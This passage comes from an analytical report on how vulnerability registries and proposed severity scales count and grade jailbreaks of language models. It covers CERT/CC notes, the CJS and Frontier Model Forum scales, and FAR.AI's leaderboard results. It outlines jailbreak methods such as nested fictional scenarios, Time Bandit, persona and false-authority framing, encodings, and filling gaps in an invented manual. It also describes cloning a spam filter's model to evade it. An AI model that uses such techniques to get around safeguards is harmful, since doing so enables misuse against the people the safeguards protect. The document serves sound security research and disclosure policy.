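An older record comes closer to treating a model's judgement as the flaw. Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter for unwanted and malicious email, wrote its scores into message headers, the technical information that travels with an email. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect these scores, use them to build a copy of Proofpoint's model, and study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that would receive good scores. The record links to a case study in ATLAS, which presents the same event as a series of attack techniques rather than as a vulnerability.

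It is unclear what MITRE counted as the vulnerability when it assigned this ID. It could be the exposure of the scores, which Proofpoint could stop by removing them from the headers, or the model's tendency to misjudge certain emails, which would remain even if the scores were hidden. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* gives the product as "n/a", although the description names it. NIST labelled the flaw "Incorrect Comparison" (CWE-697), which fits neither explanation well. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists no solution from the supplier, though NVD links to two Proofpoint advisories.

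The record was still public in 2024 and is a precedent of sorts for assigning an ID to a flaw that involves a model, but a weak one for jailbreaks, because the exposed scores gave MITRE another reason to assign the ID. The rules have also changed since MITRE published the record in March 2020, when the CVE Program largely let CNAs decide what counted as a vulnerability. A CNA applying the 2026 rules could accept the exposed scores as a vulnerability and treat the misleading emails as attacks on an imperfect defence.

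### One note for every classifier

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes its own numbered notes on vulnerabilities. It is also a CNA, but its notes do not have to correspond to CVE entries. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that many notes describe one CVE entry, some describe several, and others describe flaws outside CVE's scope. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability requires conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, but not a weakness in a named product.

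CERT/CC can publish notes on very general flaws. On 19 March 2020, it published VU#425163, which covers classifiers trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to a model's weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors.

CERT/CC defined the flaw mathematically. Let *x* be an input, *θ* the weights after training, and *f*(*θ*, *x*) the label that the classifier gives to *x*. The classifier is vulnerable if an attacker can find another input, *x′*, such that

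distance between *x* and *x′* < *ε*, but *f*(*θ*, *x′*) ≠ *f*(*θ*, *x*)

where *ε* is an arbitrarily small amount. In other words, the attacker changes the input very slightly and the label changes. The attacker can also choose what the new label will be. CERT/CC's examples include glasses with specially designed frames that fool facial recognition, and stickers on a road that made a Tesla change lanes in a demonstration. Finding such an input took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

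CERT/CC called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and so counted one flaw, however many classifiers had been trained this way. It notified no suppliers because the note did not concern any particular product. It knew of no specific practical solution. Training a classifier on altered inputs makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that the classifier is safe.

The note lists no CVE ID, although CVE has numbered a flaw in an algorithm before. CVE-2004-2761 covers MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Attackers can make two different files with the same fingerprint, so any program that relies on MD5 to verify files may accept a false one as genuine.

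Three of the note's four writers also worked with Spring on the 2020 paper, which considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. One benefit would be better communication, because academic researchers knew about these flaws but had no clear way to tell the people who ran the affected systems. An ID can also affect whether US government agencies have to repair a flaw. They must repair all "known" vulnerabilities, which usually means those in the National Vulnerability Database, and every entry in that database needs a CVE ID.

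The same fact is a reason for caution. An agency can replace MD5 with a better algorithm, but it cannot easily comply with an order to repair every classifier trained by gradient descent, because nobody knows a complete repair. The CVE rules of 2020 and 2026 both allow one ID to cover a shared specification only if there is no secure way to use it. CERT/CC's description of the flaw fits this condition fairly well if a training algorithm counts as a specification.

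### One note for two jailbreaks

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, covers two methods from different researchers. In "Inception", the user asks a chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where the chatbot has no safeguards. In the other method, the user asks the chatbot how it should not reply to a request, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions.

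CERT/CC listed Inception as working on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The other method worked on all of these except Meta AI. Both needed almost the same wording on every service, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a "systemic weakness" in many popular AI systems. It considered each jailbreak low severity on its own, but thought their wide reach increased the risk.

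CERT/CC counted the jailbreaks by method, so its structured advisory lists two vulnerabilities under one note number. Counting each method separately for each service would give 15, since Inception worked on eight services and the other method on seven. Neither jailbreak appears to have a CVE ID. The field for CVE IDs is empty in CERT/CC's data file for the note, which it last updated on 29 April 2025, four days after publication.

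The suppliers' responses help little in deciding whether 15 separate flaws existed. CERT/CC contacted most of the suppliers in early March 2025 but published a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called Inception a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It said the model had invented the internal settings shown in the researcher's example, so no real information had leaked. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, while listing it among the services on which Inception worked. These records are compatible only if "not affected" means the supplier did not consider the jailbreak a vulnerability.

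CERT/CC also reported that various suppliers had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. If a change to ChatGPT left Gemini exposed, the two services would look independently fixable under CVE's rules. CERT/CC didn't need to decide this because it was trying to warn about a problem that many suppliers shared.

CERT/CC does not always group jailbreaks in this way. In January 2025, its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) described "Time Bandit", a jailbreak of one product. The user asks about a particular period of history, either directly or through ChatGPT's search function. CERT/CC called this a single "jailbreak vulnerability" despite the two routes. The following month, according to its list of notes, it published a note in the same series on an ordinary application flaw, a prompt injection in PandasAI that could let an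 attacker run Python code.

The overview of a later CERT/CC note, *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (2025), concerns one company, Retell AI, whose service creates agents that speak on the telephone, although the title could describe a whole class of products and the note refers to "some LLM applications". CERT/CC also used the number LLM08 for excessive agency, from OWASP's 2023 list, but OWASP had changed it to LLM06 a year before the note appeared. CERT/CC's notes cover an algorithm, methods that work across suppliers, and single products, so the number of notes is no better as a count of AI flaws than the number of CVE records.

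### Why jailbreaks are hard to find in CVE

The sample of 18 records contains no jailbreaks, but this is weak evidence that CVE as a whole contains none. MITRE advises CNAs that jailbreaking may need a different label from CWE-1427, so a search for that label would miss many jailbreak records if they existed. Maugeri's adversarial category is broader, but its size does not show how many of its records, if any, concern jailbreaks.

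The two jailbreaks in VU#667211 are better evidence, because CERT/CC considered them important enough for a public warning but listed no CVE IDs for them, possibly because they do not meet the definition of a vulnerability. DeepSeek's statement supports this explanation, since in it the company distinguishes a jailbreak from a leak of real information. But DeepSeek is only one supplier, and it has an interest in the answer.

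The CVE Program's rules may also have discouraged CNAs from assigning IDs to the jailbreaks. CNAs could not exclude the jailbreaks just because they involved AI, but could have decided that they lacked the kind of security impact the rules require. The records for Strands, Theia and REMS fit this explanation, because in each case an attacker could run code or obtain confidential information.

A third possibility is that suppliers do not file. Amazon, GitLab and Microsoft have assigned IDs to prompt injection flaws in their own products, so large suppliers are not generally opposed to recording flaws that involve language models. They may be less willing to record flaws in a model's refusals, but six of the seven suppliers that CERT/CC listed for VU#667211 gave no statement, which is not evidence that they refused to file. CERT/CC is also a CNA, so suppliers' reluctance does not fully explain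 the missing IDs.

Some evidence suggests that AI flaws in general go unrecorded. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 discussions of security in AI projects on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Fewer than 0.1% of them, at most about 300, had official CVE IDs. Many people can discuss the same flaw, and some discussions may concern no vulnerability, so the figure doesn't show that 99.9% of flaws lack an ID. The discussions also cover all kinds of security problems in AI projects, from ordinary software to data, so the figure cannot show whether jailbreaks are less likely than other flaws to receive an ID.

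The requests that CNAs have refused would be the most useful evidence. The CVE list omits requests that never received an ID, so a jailbreak that a CNA rejected looks the same as one that nobody reported. If the large AI suppliers published how many jailbreak reports they considered for CVE IDs and why they turned each one down, readers could tell how much of the gap comes from the rules and how much from a failure to file.

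## Rating jailbreaks, and one set of findings counted six ways

CERT/CC had no agreed severity scale for jailbreaks when it judged Inception and its companion jailbreak to be of low severity. AI developers proposed two in the second half of 2026. These scales give a jailbreak a grade instead of a permanent number, so raters can grade it without deciding whether it is a vulnerability, though they still have to decide what counts as one jailbreak.

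### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

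The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could use jailbreaks to get past the models' protections against malicious use. Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit code.

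Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard, so the disagreement was about how much this mattered. A CVE ID would not have settled the disagreement, because CNAs assign IDs to minor and serious flaws alike. Anthropic argued that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act.

Repairing a jailbreak can also make a model less useful. The filter that Anthropic trained against the reported method, for instance, blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. A developer deciding whether to accept that drawback needs to know how serious the jailbreak is, whereas repairing an SQL injection flaw seldom requires giving anything up. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

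### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Resilient Cyber describes it as modelled on CVSS, the source of the severity scores in many CVE records. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

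A rater scores the jailbreak on four measures. One is capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, including weaker models. The highest score, 4, requires expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expert judgement to pick out what works.

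Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. It excludes security expertise because capability gain already covers that.

Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, can score 0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate score for techniques that someone could find with standard testing.

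The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, raters may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, because no repair is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with others.

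The same jailbreak can receive a different grade at a later date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A model that finds it today provides no gain, because every scanner already detects it. A CJS level is therefore hard to interpret without a date, unlike a CVE ID, which keeps its meaning.

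The CJS scale is also much narrower than CVE in some respects. It covers only cybersecurity, and Anthropic explicitly excludes tricks that make Claude reveal its hidden instructions, which the company publishes anyway. VulnCheck gave a CVE ID to a flaw of this kind in the REMS monitoring software. The difference is reasonable if REMS's supplier wanted to keep its instructions secret, but it means a jailbreak outside the CJS scale may still qualify for a CVE ID.

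### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework should help developers identify the vulnerabilities that most need attention. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

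The framework also has four measures, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the lowest and highest scores:

| Measure | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as well with existing models or tools | The model carries out cyberattacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it to others | It works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without specific redesign |
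| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two measures describe severity and the other two describe likelihood. Raters combine them into a final grade from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the grade in either direction. A jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, and the Forum expects companies to handle it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

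Suppose someone publicly posts a prompt, and anyone who pastes it into a particular advanced model can get the model to find unknown flaws in programs or write malicious software as well as it could without safeguards. This prompt scores 3 on every measure in the Forum's framework, for a total of 12, so it should get the top grade. Anthropic gave a rating of CJS-4 to a similar example, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

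Now suppose another company releases a free model that never refuses and does the same work equally well. Capability gain falls to 0 on both scales, even though nobody has repaired the first model and the prompt still works. The jailbreak becomes CJS-0, and under the Forum's framework it no longer offers the improvement that a serious grade requires.

This makes sense if the grade is meant to help a government decide whether to act, since blocking the first model would not stop anyone from using the second. But the grade then describes the first model's safeguards poorly, because they are exactly as weak as before. If every developer's safeguards failed in the same way, the capability gain from any one failure could be small, although the combined danger would be greater.

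### Instance or class as a matter of degree

Anthropic asks how many tasks "the same jailbreak technique" works on but does not say when two techniques are the same. Tom's Hardware mentions no test for this in the Forum's framework either. But the framework's highest score for scope requires a jailbreak to work on unrelated tasks without specific redesign, so a version that someone had to redesign could count as a different jailbreak. Raters would still have to decide how much change amounts to a redesign. Translating the damaged manual in the earlier example into French probably wouldn't count as one, but replacing the manual with a play might.

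A registry has to treat a jailbreak as an instance or as a class before giving it an entry. A scale of breadth makes this question easier because a rater can place a jailbreak anywhere along it. A single prompt that reveals one forbidden fact goes near the bottom, a template that works on almost anything goes near the top, and most jailbreaks are somewhere between. Anthropic likewise distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock only requests that its filters stop as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones, which unblock a wide range of harmful behaviour. It gives no percentage at which a jailbreak becomes universal.

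0DIN goes further by including the number of affected products in its score. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the example of a tactic that affects 3 of 5 suppliers and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 80%. The share of suppliers counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, and the share of subjects and the quality of the answers for 30% each, so the tactic scores 6.95 out of 10.

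Seven vulnerable models from three suppliers could get several IDs under CVE's rules, but here they contribute to one score for one tactic. The number of suppliers counts for more than the number of models, so a tactic that works on six models from one company scores lower than one that works on six models from six companies, other things being equal. This partly accounts for the possibility that one company's models share a weakness.

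The choice of unit still affects the grade. Suppose a researcher's template makes a model write malicious software and also find flaws in programs. If the researcher reports it as one jailbreak, it might score 3 for gain, 3 for scope, 3 for deployment and 1 for discovery under the Forum's framework, a total of 10. If the researcher reports a separate version for each task, and raters treat each as a jailbreak with only one use, each would lose its 3 points for scope and score 7. The company then has two moderately serious findings instead of one very serious one. Anthropic's raters could correct for this by raising the level of jailbreaks that are worse in combination, but only if they notice the connection.

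### Developers as judges of their own products

An obvious objection to both schemes is that developers would be grading flaws in their own products. The Forum's founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all sell AI models. Anthropic proposed its scale just after export controls had led it to suspend two of its products. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the finding that led to the suspension would probably score 0 for capability gain and therefore get the lowest grade.

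Anthropic can reply that raters may not lower a grade below the calculated level, and that it drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Amazon's researchers had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing. Outside researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting flaws, and anyone may comment on either draft. Because the criteria are published, critics can at least identify the score they disagree with, which was difficult when a company could just call a jailbreak "narrow".

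The rule against lowering grades is weaker than it seems, because it applies only after someone has scored the four measures, and it never applies if a developer scores capability gain as 0. That score also requires the most access to check, since an outsider would need the full jailbreak, a sample of its output and several other models for comparison. Neither draft's published criteria require whoever scores a jailbreak to be independent of the company that made the model. It would be better for an independent laboratory to score capability gain, or at least to review every score of 0.

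### FAR.AI's 448 and 249

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, compared safeguards from the outside in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks on four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls such a jailbreak a "reusable key".

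They built the jailbreaks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 were core strategies, which carry the harmful request. One, much like the damaged manual, asks the model to fill gaps in an invented technical book. The rest were 21 additions, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority; 17 ways of transforming the text, such as putting it in code; and 6 follow-up messages. Software combined these at random to make 1,000 of the jailbreaks, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500.

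Testing every jailbreak on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues worked in three stages. They first tried each jailbreak on 8 requests per domain, and kept it for any domain where it succeeded on at least half. They tried the survivors on 24 further requests, again keeping those that succeeded on half. The last stage used all 72 requests in the domain, and a jailbreak had to succeed on at least 54. These were the results:

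| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An automated system judged the answers. It agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 600, and its mistakes mostly made the models look safer than they were. It wrongly reported success for 2.3% of the failed attempts, but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including a third of those in biology. Neither search found a universal biological jailbreak of Grok 4.5, but the judge's missed successes make that result less certain.

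Neither of the developers' scales could grade these totals. Both scales cover only cyberattacks, while four of FAR.AI's five domains concern physical weapons. Timm and colleagues also did not directly measure whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so even the cyber jailbreaks have no score for capability gain.

### What "distinct" means

FAR.AI described the 448 and 249 as "distinct" universal jailbreaks. It counted each variant, meaning one combination of techniques with every detail fixed. If a jailbreak presents the request as structured data, changing the format from JSON to XML makes another variant, which counts separately. A variant that meets the threshold in three domains counts once in the total.

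This unit works for testing, because the software needs an exact text to send, but it is less suitable for counting weaknesses. More than 100 million valid variants exist, and 6.3% of the random ones were universal on Grok 4.5. If the sample was representative, Grok had at least six million universal jailbreaks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1.8%, had nearly two million. The reported totals are much smaller because FAR.AI tried only 1,500 variants. The tester's variants succeeded on Grok 77% of the time, so another 500 like them might have added hundreds to Grok's total without revealing any new kind of problem.

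Timm and colleagues' own analysis supports this reading. They concluded that the tester's choices improved attacks on weak points the random search had already exposed, rather than exposing different ones. The tester also relied on a fairly small set of effective techniques, so many of the 385 successful variants probably had much in common.

They allowed for such near-duplicates in one place, an estimate of what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. They measured the similarity of two jailbreaks by the techniques they share, ignoring any that all the jailbreaks have in common:

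similarity = techniques in both ÷ techniques in either

Suppose one jailbreak combines the technical book, a persona and one code, and a second combines the same book and persona with a different code. They share two techniques out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. Timm and colleagues then calculated an effective number of jailbreaks. When all *n* jailbreaks have equal weight, this is

effective number = *n*² ÷ sum of the similarities between all ordered pairs

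where each jailbreak is also paired with itself, with a similarity of 1. For these two, the result is 4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or about 1.3. Ten jailbreaks with nothing in common would count as 10, and ten made from identical techniques would count as 1. In the full calculation, jailbreaks that are more likely to pass the attacker's tests have more weight.

This is the closest any of these schemes comes to a rule for when two jailbreaks are the same, and it treats sameness, like breadth, as a matter of degree. One weakness is that it compares how people built the jailbreaks, not how a model fails. Two very different texts might exploit the same gap in a model's training, which a developer might close with one repair. Timm and colleagues used the effective number only to adjust the cost and did not change the totals of 448 and 249.

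### The same findings under six rules

The table shows how many entries would cover FAR.AI's findings under each registry's rules. Only the first row contains reported figures. The other rows are an interpretation of the rules, and none of the registries has counted these findings.

| Rule | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 448 | 249 | Every variant that clears the 75% bar in at least one domain counts |
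| AVID | 1 to 448 reports | 1 to 249 reports | A report can cover a whole set of tests or a single jailbreak |
| CVE | 0 to 23 IDs | 0 to 23 IDs | The answer depends on whether a jailbreak qualifies and which ones are independently fixable |
| CWE | 0 to 3 weaknesses, shared by both models | The same entries | No existing entry fits a failed refusal well, but three fit partly |
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 technique, shared by both models | The same entry | LLM Jailbreak covers all of them |
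| OWASP | 1 risk, shared by both models | The same entry | Prompt Injection includes jailbreaking |

AVID allows the widest range of counts because it doesn't fix how much a report covers. Someone could submit FAR.AI's whole test of Grok as one measurement or each successful variant separately. The findings would currently add no vulnerabilities, the level above reports, because AVID has stopped creating them. If it resumed and grouped the reports by model and kind of harm, as it did for gender bias in BERT, Grok 4.5 would have four vulnerabilities, one for each domain in which FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak.

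For CVE, a CNA that treats refusal training as an inherently imperfect defence would assign no IDs. One that accepted the jailbreaks as vulnerabilities but could not tell which were independently fixable would assign one ID per model. The upper figure assumes that all 23 core strategies produced universal jailbreaks and that each needed its own repair. FAR.AI did not retrain the models, so its results don't show whether this is true. A CNA could also try to separate the additions and codes, but every variant needs a core strategy, so repairing the flaws behind the core strategies would stop them all.

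The three possible CWE entries are CWE-693 (Protection Mechanism Failure) for the safeguards as a whole, CWE-1426 for unchecked output, and CWE-1039 for disguised inputs that a system fails to recognize. An analyst who insisted on a base entry that describes a failed refusal would find none. The CWE, ATLAS and OWASP counts would each be the same for one universal jailbreak or for six million.

Adding the two models' totals also counts some jailbreaks twice. FAR.AI's figures add up to 697, but the same variants ran on both models, and some worked on both. Of the tester's 500 variants, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. That makes 616, so at least 116 must have been universal on both. Counting each jailbreak once, however many models it affected, as 0DIN does with its tactics, would give a total between 448 and 581.

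### Which comparisons survive

FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Any count that includes jailbreaks and keeps the models separate will show this difference, because grouping can reduce 448 jailbreaks to one but not to zero. Counts based on ATLAS, OWASP or CWE entries don't show it, because those entries are not about particular models.

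A universal jailbreak may exist even when this test finds none. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 300,000 out of 100 million variants. Timm and colleagues also left out dynamic methods, which repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers and can be especially effective against strong safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an article co-written by one of the FAR.AI researchers, reports that someone has since found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

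The comparison between Grok and Gemini is less certain. Grok has 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks in the random search, but only 1.7 times as many among the tester's variants. Grok's lead disappears if we count domains with at least one universal jailbreak, because Grok has four and Gemini has at least four. If each model received one CVE ID, their counts would be equal.

There is still good evidence that Grok was easier to jailbreak. On average, FAR.AI spent $58 for each universal jailbreak its random search found on Grok, and $278 for each one on Gemini. These averages use the raw counts, so near-duplicates make both models look cheaper to break. In the estimate that discounts near-duplicates, the median cost across the five domains was $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. Grok remained cheaper at every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, but Gemini cost about 2.4 times as much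 in this estimate, down from nearly five times as much in the raw averages. The two estimates also differ in other ways, and both depend partly on what each company charges for its model, so neither ratio measures how many more weaknesses Grok had.

Success rates avoid some of these problems, because adding more variants does not automatically increase them. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini by average success rate. The random and chosen variants gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical orders), though the rates were higher for the chosen variants. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a later tracker by the safety company Gray Swan also uses rates. It reports that prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within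 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These rates depend on the number of attacks, since a model that resists 15 may still be compromised by another.

Changing the unit can reverse a comparison between two versions of a model. The random search found more universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 than of its predecessor, Grok 4.3, so the newer version was worse by that count. But the tester's variants had included 10 universal biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5, while both versions remained vulnerable in the other domains, so the newer version was better by the number of vulnerable domains. Someone worried mainly about biological weapons might prefer the count by domain, but the automated judge's high error rate in biology makes that count the less reliable of the two.
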